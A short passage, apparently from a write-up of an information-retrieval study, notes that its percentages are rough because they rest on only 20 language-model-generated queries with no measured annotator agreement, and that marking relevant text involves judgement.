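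These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 queries, all generated by a language model, and the researchers didn't measure how well the annotators agreed. Choosing the relevant text is also partly a matter of judgement. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators marked a single sentence in one passage and about three-quarters of another.
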